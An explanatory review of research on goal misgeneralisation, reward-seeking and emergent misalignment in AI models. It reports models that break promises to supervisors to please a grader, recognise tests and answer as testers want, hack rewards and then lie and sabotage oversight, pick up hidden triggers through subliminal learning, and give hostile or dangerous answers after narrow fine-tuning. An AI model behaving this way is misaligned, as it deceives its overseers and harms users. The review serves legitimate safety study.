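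Rare examples can fail to correct a wrong goal because ignoring them barely lowers the average score. Suppose each maze is worth at most 1 point and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of them. A mouse that always goes to the corner still scores within 0.01 points of the best possible average. If training can stop at any policy that close to the best, it can stop at this one. The theorem doesn't prove that training will stop there, because that depends on the learning method's inductive bias.

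Adding variety also requires knowing what to vary. Koch and colleagues knew to move the coin because they had designed the confusion. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, when its user always met friends in restaurants. It might learn to book restaurants rather than to arrange what the user prefers, and the developers would have had to anticipate a pandemic to catch this mistake. Similarly, clean water has been cheap and plentiful throughout the training of every system built in a rich country, and few developers would think to vary that.

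Some variety in training helps create the problem. An agent trained on a single maze tends to memorise the moves, and it fails harmlessly when the maze changes. It must train on many mazes to learn general navigation skills, which it needs to navigate competently to the wrong place. Varied training protects against a wrong goal only if it varies the feature that the goal depends on.

### Letting the training find the hard cases

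Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a remedy that searches for such features automatically. It relies on regret, which is how much less a policy $\pi$ earns in a level $L$ than the best possible policy would. If $V(\pi, L)$ is the expected reward, the method looks for the policy whose worst regret is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{L}\,\Big[\max_{\pi'} V(\pi', L) - V(\pi, L)\Big].$$

In the cheese maze, a mouse that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a regret of about 1 when it isn't. If the cheese is rarely elsewhere, the mouse's average regret is tiny, but its worst-case regret is still as high as possible. A second program selects training mazes where the mouse does badly, so the mouse sees the cheese away from the corner much more often.

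In theory, a policy that nearly solves this problem can't misgeneralise within the set of levels the second program may choose from. In practice, the method worked in the corner maze when only 1% of the original levels had the cheese elsewhere. The best version largely prevented the fault in all three games even when the proportion was one level in 100,000, but the researchers had supplied it with the highest achievable score for each level. A version that had to estimate that score from experience did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game, because agents seldom achieved a high score by chance when chests were scarce.

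With this remedy, designers don't have to guess which proxy an agent will learn, but they still have to build a simulator in which the cheese can move and supply a correct reward when it does. If the original levels never separate the two goals, the method works only when the program can edit a level into one that does. Such an edit isn't always possible, since rearranging restaurant bookings, for example, can't simulate a pandemic.

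Shah and colleagues suggested an alternative for situations that nobody foresaw. A developer could keep several models that fit the training data equally well and have the system ask a person when the models disagree. If one model had learned to find coins and another to run right, they would disagree as soon as the coin moved. But the models may disagree about nearly everything unfamiliar, and then the system would ask for help too often to be useful.

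### Which goal will a system learn?

Shah and colleagues acknowledged that their account shows when a system could learn a wrong goal but doesn't predict whether it will. Koch and colleagues suggested that a substitute goal should be easier to learn if it is simpler than the intended one, easier to detect, or in effect rewarded more often, as keys were relative to chests.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to make such predictions precise. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve agents learned to reach a single object, such as a red cross, and the other 96 then trained on a second object. The researchers tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some colours and shapes that no agent had seen in training.

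An agent's early training continued to affect its choices after it had moved on to another goal. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each feature of an object has a value, and the object's value is the sum. In simplified form, training on an object with features $\phi$ changes the values $w$ to

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{v - \phi \cdot w}{\lVert \phi \rVert^2}\,\phi,$$

where $v$ is the total value that the object reaches by the end of training.

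Suppose $v$ is 2 and every feature starts at zero. Training on a red cross makes "red" and "cross" worth 1 each. If the agent then trains on a black cross, that object already has a value of 1 from its shape, so "black" and "cross" rise by only 0.5 each. The agent ends with "cross" at 1.5, "red" at 1 and "black" at 0.5. It will therefore prefer a red ring to a black one, although its latest training rewarded only a black object.

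The real agents showed the same pattern. Values from the first stage persisted, and a feature that appeared in both stages became stronger and limited how much the agents learned to value the new feature beside it. The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others. The researchers fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, and it then predicted the preferences of agents trained in two.

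That result is promising, but the setting was narrow. Brown and Young used one kind of network and one kind of maze, and trained each agent only once. A version of their model that ignored the order of training did nearly as well, so order explained only a small part of the differences. Shape also tended to matter more than colour in their mazes, which reverses the result with the yellow star and the red gem. Both teams trained networks on pictures of mazes with the same learning algorithm, so knowing the algorithm and the type of input was not enough to predict what an agent would pursue.

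### Does "goal" claim too much?

People can describe almost anything as having a goal. Hubinger and colleagues noted that even a bottle cap perfectly achieves the aim of behaving like a bottle cap. A sceptic may therefore think that "the agent wanted to reach the end of the level" is just a colourful way of saying that it ran to the right.

A further experiment by Langosco and colleagues partly supports the sceptic. Their agent had two parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated how much reward to expect. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of a level, and a coin in view made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases, though it should have stopped there if its goal had been to reach the wall. "Reach the end" had described its earlier behaviour well, but "keep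 moving right" was more accurate. The actor's behaviour was also inconsistent with the critic's estimates.

The usual reply is that a goal is a summary of behaviour, and a useful one if it predicts what the system will do next. Koch and colleagues borrowed this position from the "intentional stance", the philosophical view that a system has a goal if describing it that way helps to predict it. Brown and Young provide a test. They gave each object a score for each agent, and assumed that the agent would choose object $A$ over object $B$ with probability

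$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B))}}.$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the object pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The scores would not have predicted its choices so well if its preference in each pair had been unrelated to its preferences in the others. Training did not require this consistency, because each stage rewarded only one object.

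The line between goals and capabilities is less firm. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it a sensible way to describe behaviour, but presents agents for which one remedy reduces both kinds of failure. These agents propose their own targets, and the remedy helps them judge which ones they can reach. This requires them to know their own abilities, and it also makes them less likely to pursue a bad target. An engineer might find no separate "goal" and "ability" parts to repair.

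So the word is justified as a prediction about behaviour in situations like those tested, but not as a claim about what is inside the system or how it will behave when someone makes the wall permeable.

### Is reward what the system is after?

A different objection, made in *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), is that people wrongly expect a trained agent to seek reward. In the common training methods Turner had in mind, a reward is a number used to adjust the network so that certain actions become more likely in similar situations. An agent that earns rewards for putting rubbish in a bin gets better at noticing rubbish, picking it up and binning it, but it need not think about reward at all. If it later learns that a button delivers reward, it has no particular reason to press the button, because it has no history of acting for the sake of reward.

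Turner added that selecting for a result doesn't guarantee a system that aims at it, since evolution selected for reproduction, yet people don't care mainly about reproducing. On this view, researchers should ask which habits their rewards will strengthen instead of looking for an objective that would be safe to maximise.

On this view, the CoinRun result needs no special explanation, because training reinforced running to the right. The view counts against the idea of inner alignment, which assumes that the system's own objective should match the training objective. It is less of a problem for the definition by Shah's team, which compares the system's behaviour with what the designers intended. The designers wanted the agent to collect coins, and it ran past them, whether or not it had ever represented reward.

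Turner also allowed for exceptions. An agent that already acts for the sake of reward will become more inclined to do so. Training on many different tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, since reward is what the tasks have in common. Turner had also not yet analysed systems that begin as pretrained language models. Modern chatbots and coding agents begin this way and are trained on many different tasks.

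Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, tried to accommodate both sides. Suppose a developer rewards a coding model for passing tests and for pleasing a reward model. A model that seeks reward can earn the maximum. A model with a different long-term goal can also earn it by behaving well so that the developer will deploy it, although having to hide that goal may put it at some disadvantage. So can a model with a collection of habits, each suited to some of the tasks. Mallen and Shlegeris use "motivation" only as a way to predict behaviour, so even "close every bracket you open" counts as a motivation.

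A developer therefore can't tell from high reward which of these they have produced. Mallen and Shlegeris expect the answer to depend on influences such as simplicity, speed and what the model learned in pretraining. They also point out that if the reward is flawed, the intended motivation will not earn the maximum reward, so training works against it.

### Language models that follow the grader

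The early language-model cases were hard to classify. InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues speculated that its training questions were mostly innocent, so it learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first. If those raters would have preferred the harmful answer, the feedback was wrong and this was not goal misgeneralisation.

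A more recent paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), tested directly whether a model follows reward. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents stating that the grader, the automatic process that scores answers, rewards finishing the task, but that OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. They trained a second copy on documents stating the reverse. Then they gave both copies a programming task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

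| Promises broken (%) | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of o3 | 40 | 24 |
| Later version of o3 | 87 | 9 |

The later version mostly did what it believed the grader rewarded, and went against the leaders' supposed wishes in both cases. There was a similar trend in 14 coding tests, where the documents concerned harmless matters such as which quotation marks to use, and the model increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers as training went on. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, so it had not simply become more suggestible.

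This is the best evidence so far against a strong reading of Turner's argument, because beliefs about reward clearly changed what the model did. It doesn't show that the model valued reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues deliberately counted a model as reward-seeking even if it pleased the grader only to protect some other aim. The results also come from versions of o3 without safety training, so they don't measure the behaviour of the model OpenAI released.

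Whether this is goal misgeneralisation depends on whether o3's graders were correct. If they always rewarded what OpenAI wanted, the model learned "do what the grader rewards" from correct feedback, just as the CoinRun agent learned to run right. If some of them rewarded cheating, the objective was also at fault. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a wrong objective and a misgeneralised goal can occur in one system. In a separate experiment, training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat for reward raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

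Moving the coin in CoinRun lowers the reward of an agent that runs past it, so training can correct the agent. Varying the environment may not correct a model that works out what each grader wants, because the model will earn a high reward in every new environment. Developers would need evidence of its goal other than reward. Højmark and colleagues found that such evidence is difficult to get, because models sometimes recognised a conflict between grader and user as a test and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted.

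Checking each step of a model's work may catch some errors that a score for the final answer misses. However, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the evidence for this comes mainly from mathematical reasoning, where a checker can judge each step separately. That evidence does not show that step-by-step checking can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task. The CoinRun agent, for example, pursued the wrong objective, but each of its jumps would have passed such a check.

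## Why does narrow training sometimes change a model's behaviour everywhere?

The CoinRun agent's wrong goal appeared when researchers moved a coin in the game it had trained on. Language models can apply what they learned to situations much less like their training. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chatbots (trained finished models a little more) on about 6,000 requests for help with Python code. Each request was paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not told about. Afterwards the models gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

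Emergent misalignment is researchers' term for broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of flawed examples. Bad data, wrong objectives and misgeneralised goals each plausibly explain part of it, because the data were flawed, training rewarded the model for reproducing the flaws, and the model generalised from them in a way nobody intended.

### What the insecure-code controls rule out

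Betley's team compared the misaligned models with two others. They trained the first on the same requests but with secure answers, and it stayed well behaved, so neither fine-tuning in general nor fine-tuning on code caused the misalignment. They trained the second on the same insecure answers but rewrote the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a good reason, such as teaching a class. That model also behaved well on the standard test questions.

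The insecure code was identical in both datasets, so the code alone can't explain the hostility. The datasets differed in whether that code gave users what they had requested or betrayed them. Requests are data too, so this is still a difference in the data, but someone who checked only the answers for errors would have found the same errors in the harmful dataset and the harmless one.

Two accounts of this result compete. On the first, a language model learns in pretraining to imitate many kinds of writer, and the fine-tuning examples act as evidence about which character the chatbot is. Suppose a malicious assistant is $r$ times as likely as a helpful one to give a particular kind of answer. After $k$ such answers, the odds are

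$$\frac{P(\text{malicious} \mid k \text{ answers})}{P(\text{helpful} \mid k \text{ answers})} = \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{helpful})}\; r^{k}.$$

If the odds start at 1 to 1,000 and $r$ is 10, three answers make the two characters equally likely, and six make the malicious one a thousand times likelier. When a teacher has asked for insecure code, a helpful assistant would write it too, so $r$ is about 1 and the odds barely change. No one thinks a network does this calculation explicitly, but it shows how an innocent reason for the request could cancel the effect of the same code.

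The rival account explains the change without assuming that the model takes on a character. Many rules fit the insecure-code examples, including "act against the user's interests" and "put flaws in Python code, but behave normally otherwise". The broad rule may be easier for training to find because it has no exception to learn. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that broad misalignment is easier to induce than the narrow kind. This account also explains the teaching example, because code that the user asked for doesn't support a rule about acting against users. The teaching control is therefore good evidence that the code alone isn't the cause, but it doesn't show which of the two accounts is right.

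*Conditional misalignment* repeated the test on seven copies of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code that had been requested for innocent reasons. They gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the researchers put those questions in classroom wording like that of the training requests, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Copies trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording, and GPT-4o trained on the innocent requests reached only 0.3%. So in at least one model, the innocent reasons had partly hidden misbehaviour that appeared when questions resembled the training requests.

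Diluting the bad examples had a similar effect. When 20% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, so a developer who tested it only with such questions would have called it safe. When told to write its answers in a Python template, the same model gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

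### Bad advice, bad rewards and models without safety training

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested training data other than insecure code. They had GPT-4o write correct and incorrect answers to questions about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, then trained models on those answers. Training on incorrect answers in any of these subjects caused broad misalignment, while training on correct ones didn't. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice.

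Narrow training can make a model broadly misaligned even if the model never had safety training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned such a version of GPT-4o on bad advice, and it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version. Before fine-tuning, it gave some harmful answers, but only in a few narrow areas. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the effect in its subtitle as an erosion of safety alignment, but losing a trained habit of refusing harmful requests can't fully explain what happened to this model.

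Another experiment replaced the example answers with rewards. The reasoning model o3-mini wrote its own answers, and an automatic grader gave higher scores to inaccurate ones. This too produced broad misalignment in several subjects. In the earlier experiments, a model could have picked up a malicious tone from thousands of written answers, but here it received only a number. The reward was a wrong objective, which explains why the model gave bad car advice. It doesn't explain the broader misalignment, because the grader never rewarded anything like robbing a bank.

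### The persona features

To see what fine-tuning had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate directions, called features. Each feature tends to respond to a recognisable theme. They looked for features that had become more active after training on bad advice, then tested whether these caused the misbehaviour. If $h$ is the network's activity at some layer and $d$ is a feature's direction, they replaced $h$ with

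$$h' = h + \alpha d,$$

where a positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it.

"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" narrowed 2.1 million features to ten that could control misalignment. The most influential, which it calls a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Some reasoning models rewarded for bad answers also wrote in their reasoning that they were taking on a "bad boy persona".

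*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found comparable features in four openly available models. Strengthening one feature in Gemma 3 made 62% of its answers misaligned, while fine-tuning on bad advice made at most 35% misaligned. Strengthening features picked at random from those that had shifted most caused almost no misalignment, so the effect depended on which feature was strengthened. The kind of misalignment also varied by feature. In Gemma 2, one led to megalomaniac declarations, another to lectures on how men and women should behave, and a third to calls for mass mobilisation.

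Vetter and colleagues then asked where the features came from. They searched a million web documents, as a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training text, and the documents that activated the features most strongly were about villains and domination. The results so far fit the character account very well, but fine-tuning on those human-written documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, whereas fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had generated from the same content did. Wang and colleagues also had mixed results with human-written data.

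A chatbot may learn different things from reading about villains and from answering as one. A story describes a tyrant from outside, while a question-and-answer pair trains the chatbot to answer as the tyrant. Vetter and colleagues could not rule out another explanation, that something in the phrasing of machine-written text matters. Under either explanation, a developer who filtered training text only by subject would miss part of the cause.

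### How well does the finding replicate?

Many teams have reproduced emergent misalignment, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the test. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* reports that Betley's team found the effect strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Vetter and colleagues trained four models on bad medical, legal and security advice, and between 17% and 35% of the models' answers were misaligned.

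Most of these figures come from the same eight questions, with another language model judging the answers. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn that the rates change with the questions, the judge and the cut-off for a bad answer, and can fail to separate malice from lost ability. They tested eight models on 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in quite different ways.

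Fine-tuning on harmless data can also lead a model to give answers that count as misaligned. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports an experiment with a dataset of unpopular aesthetic tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The fine-tuned model gave 918 coherent answers, of which 54 (5.9%) counted as misaligned. A dataset of scatological preferences produced a rate of 4.5%. These rates are close to the 4% that another team had measured after training on insecure code. Either strange tastes are enough to shift a model towards an unpleasant character, or a rate of a few per cent is poor evidence that a model has learned malice.

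Researchers also disagree about how easily this misalignment can be reversed. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the misalignment, and further training on risky advice didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. They tested only one model, so their result doesn't overturn OpenAI's, but it shows how easily the effect of an accidental feature of a dataset can be mistaken for a change in the model's character.

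### Traits that pass through numbers

In the experiments with code and advice, a careful reader could find something wrong with the training examples. A group that included Alex Cloud, a research fellow at Anthropic, used training data without such visible faults. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* describes how the group fine-tuned a "teacher" model to like owls, had it continue sequences of numbers, and then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl. Students also became more likely to give dangerous answers after training on numbers from a misaligned teacher, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

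Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filter had missed some meaningful references to the trait. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers does no better than chance at picking out the ones that carry a trait. The effect also appeared when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when, for example, the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model. If the numbers had contained a hidden message about owls that any model could read, changing the student should not have mattered so much.

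A short calculation suggests why it did. Suppose teacher and student start from the same parameters $\theta_0$, and the teacher's owl training moves its parameters by a small amount $\Delta$. For any input, such as a string of numbers, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ records how the output responds to each parameter. If the student takes one small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by $\eta J^{\top} J \Delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

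$$\Delta \cdot \big(\eta J^{\top} J \Delta\big) = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0 .$$

So the student never moves away from the teacher, and usually moves towards it, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from different parameters, the difference in outputs is no longer $J\Delta$ and the guarantee no longer holds. Cloud's team proved a result of this kind, but it doesn't guarantee that the student moves far enough to start generating text about owls.

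Later experiments show that a shared starting point makes transfer much stronger but is not strictly necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) did find transfer between models with different starting parameters, pretraining text, sizes and designs. When the training data was numbers, though, this transfer was usually much weaker than between identical models. When teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference for the chosen animal than any control student, and the typical gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their starting parameters and the order of their pretraining text, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

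The numbers do contain a trace of the teacher's preference, but not one that a person or a keyword filter would find. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's answers, then built new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In three Pythia models, these sequences still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that approximately recovers the teacher's instructions from the numbers, even when the student hardly changes, as happened with two Llama 3 students.

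Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, think the whole effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the model's own unchanged. In their tests the effect was strongest with a moderate number of added parameters and vanished when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt. In a test of whether a love of wolves would transfer, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training. Tang and colleagues have since produced the effect in a Pythia model without LoRA, so "artefact" seems too strong. Still, the dependence on the prompt resembles the hidden misalignment of the GPT-4.1 copies.

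The effect extends beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student model trained on numbers the teacher generated answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and for none of the others. In another test, the teacher cheated at a chess game it couldn't otherwise win. The student, trained on the teacher's probabilities for number sequences, tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% before training.

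Subliminal learning passes the single-change test for a data explanation, since students trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers don't acquire the trait. But the usual remedy for bad data, inspecting the examples and removing the bad ones, can't help if no example is bad in itself and the harm depends on which model is trained on them.

### When learned cheating spreads

Betley's team had chosen their insecure code deliberately. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which tested whether ordinary training could have the same effect. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning in real coding environments the company had used to develop Claude. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise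 Reward* reports that its scores on all the company's misalignment tests rose sharply at the point when it learned to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model also began to consider harmful goals and cooperate with imagined bad actors.

The model had the information about cheating before its scores rose, so reading about cheating was not enough to raise them. Something about practising it, or being rewarded for it, made the difference. Anthropic's later experiment with 80 flawed environments showed a similar spread. The effect was milder at OpenAI, where Wang and colleagues trained a model that hacked its rewards on real coding tasks. They saw more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment.

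In some training runs, Anthropic then told the model that cheating on the tasks was allowed. The model still earned rewards for cheating, but its other misbehaviour fell substantially. When the instructions strictly forbade cheating and the model learned to do it anyway, it became more likely to lie and sabotage, according to The Decoder's headline. The faulty reward therefore explains why the model cheated, but not why cheating led to other misbehaviour, since the reward was equally faulty in the runs where that happened much less.

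Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. The character account explains it naturally, because an assistant that cheats with permission is obedient, unlike one that cheats against orders. A simpler explanation is that if an instruction already gets the model to misbehave, training has little left to change, and what it does change may stay tied to the instruction. *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (Wichers et al., 2025) tested this idea with traits that have no moral meaning. A model was trained to give playful, brief answers, and was asked to be brief during training. When the request was removed after training, the model kept nearly all the playfulness it would otherwise have learned, but almost none of the brevity. The character account does not explain this result well, because being brief without permission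 is not a sign of bad character.

A model trained with this technique can also still misbehave when prompted. In *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time*, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model behaved well without that instruction, but telling it that it was evil, or even that it wrote secure code, brought some of the misbehaviour back. *Conditional misalignment* reports a more worrying case, in which researchers trained GPT-4.1 on innocuous facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, together with an instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when role-playing. The resulting models almost never claimed to be Hitler by default, but they nearly always did when given the instruction again, and sometimes did when told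 never to adopt unexpected characters.

Training a model on answers it has written itself, as reinforcement learning does, reduced this problem but didn't remove it. In a test where GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately wrong trivia answers, repeating the training instruction led it to give misaligned answers 12% of the time if it had written the training answers itself and 22% if another model had written them. Anthropic notes that the technique sometimes works less well after more passes through the training data.

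### Does text about misbehaving AI make AI misbehave?

If a chatbot draws its character from pretraining, the web's many stories about treacherous machines might make it more likely to act like them. Alex Turner called this self-fulfilling misalignment in 2025. The fault would again lie in the data, but in its descriptions of machines like the one being trained rather than in a gap like the missing faces in the Gender Shades audit.

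In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether the text about AI in a model's training data affects how the model behaves. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only that text. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with hostile robots and other non-human villains. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus a large set of machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then described a situation to each model, such as designing its own successor, and had it choose between a safe action and a harmful one.

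| Harmful choices before post-training (%) | Questions used to write the added documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

The last row shows the strongest result. The added documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions, so the model might have done well there by remembering the approved choice. That is less likely because its score was equally low on the second set, for which the researchers wrote no documents. The advantage also remained after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had read about well-behaved AI made the harmful choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

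The evidence that bad stories do harm is weaker. A model that picked at random would score 50%, so scores of 45% and 51% may reflect near-random choice more than a tendency to misbehave. On the second set of questions, the additional bad documents made no difference, and after post-training the model trained on them behaved better than the ordinary one. Removing text about AI helped, but the filter removed neutral discussion as well as frightening stories, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered.

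Tice and colleagues acknowledge that two-way choices are a simple test and that their models are far behind the best ones. They also trained each model only once. The practical lesson still seems sound. Adding good examples helped more than deleting bad ones, and adding them in roughly the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit. This also lowered average scores on tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

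### A character or a general rule?

If the character account is right, changing the characters a model knows, or what an act implies about the person doing it, should change how far misbehaviour spreads. Two experiments have tried this, and neither stopped the spread. Tice and colleagues found that their documents about well-behaved AI did not protect a model against emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a model that read about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour before it learned to cheat on 103 altered coding problems. Its misbehaviour still spread, although an instruction given at the time of the act had worked for Anthropic. Perhaps, as the title *Shallow Beliefs* suggests, the documents did not change the model's beliefs deeply enough to alter what it took cheating to mean.

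If the general-rule account is right, misbehaviour should fade as questions become less like the training examples. Li and colleagues tested this on 822 real user prompts. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal activity on each prompt lay from its average activity on the training data. Then they fine-tuned the model and had a judge score how evil its answers were. Prompts further from the training data tended to get less evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Presenting the same training content as code instead of advice roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers.

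They then compared fine-tuned models with ones they had instructed to be evil. If fine-tuning had activated a general evil persona, the two should have behaved alike. On a broader set of prompts, the average correlation between distance and evil behaviour was −0.75 for the fine-tuned models and only −0.08 for the instructed ones. But the results varied a lot between models. In Olmo, one of the four, evil behaviour declined with distance as much in the instructed version as in the fine-tuned one, and in Gemma the instructed version became more evil with distance.

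Another result counts against the idea that all misaligned models share a single villainous character. Li and colleagues took an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice and removed the direction associated with its own misalignment, which cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the direction they had found in a model trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.3%. People who explain misalignment through characters can accept this by allowing for several characters, each tied to certain cues, and *Conditional misalignment* proposes something similar. But each added character or cue makes it harder to say what result would refute the explanation.

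The accounts may be compatible. Wang and colleagues suggested that broad misalignment is easy to learn because the model already has a representation of it from pretraining. In that case, a character would make the general rule simple, because one small change to an existing feature fits all the examples, while the narrower rule "flaws in Python code only" has to be learned from scratch.

To separate the accounts, researchers would need to vary character and similarity independently. They could pretrain a model on text with no malicious characters, human or machine, and then fine-tune it on insecure code. If it still became hostile to users across unrelated subjects, it could not have learned the behaviour from malicious characters in its pretraining text. They could also write two sets of training examples that are equally similar to the test questions, one that only a malicious speaker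 would produce and one that a careless speaker might. If the misbehaviour spread further with one set than the other, similarity would be hard to use as an explanation.

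## How did each explanation shape research, funding and law?

People build different remedies depending on which part of a system they blame. After the Gender Shades audit, companies collected more photographs of faces. After narrow fine-tuning turned chatbots hostile, researchers searched the models' internal activity for the cause. These choices have affected conference programmes, incident databases and European law. Money and the arrival of chatbots have affected them too, so the influence of any one explanation is hard to measure.

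### Remedies for each explanation

Researchers who blamed the data first had to find out what was in it. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, like those supplied with electronic components, stating how its creators collected the data, what it contains and what it is suitable for. With datasheets from the face-analysis companies, the Gender Shades auditors could have checked whether darker-skinned women were missing from the training photographs. A datasheet doesn't fix the data, though, and balanced test sets and bias audits had more visible effects because companies had a reason to close a gap in error rates once it was published.

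To measure such a gap, an auditor has to know who belongs to which group. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences* explains why organisations often lack this information. Privacy laws restrict the collection of data on race, religion and sexuality, and corporate lawyers usually advise against it. People leave answers blank on forms, and guesses based on other information about them are largely inaccurate. Collecting more data can also expand surveillance of the groups it is supposed to protect.

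Partnership on AI's most revealing example is the risk score that helps a court decide whether to hold someone before trial. Most of the debate has been about whether the scores are biased, but detaining people because of a statistical correlation, rather than anything to do with the current charge, already departs from legal norms. Recording defendants' race would help correct the bias but would "draw attention away from harms inherent to the system".

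People who blamed the objective tried to learn a reward from human judgements instead of writing one by hand. Paul Christiano, who had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", led an influential 2017 paper on the method. People compare pairs of outputs, and a reward model learns a score $r$ for each output so that the chance of someone preferring $A$ to $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

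If people choose $A$ in 70% of comparisons, the fitted difference between the scores is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. It is the same whether everyone leans slightly towards $A$, or 70% of people always choose $A$ and the other 30% always choose $B$. In the second case, a system that maximises the score will always give the minority the answer they reject. Learning the reward avoids the mistakes of a hand-written one, but it doesn't settle whose preferences should count.

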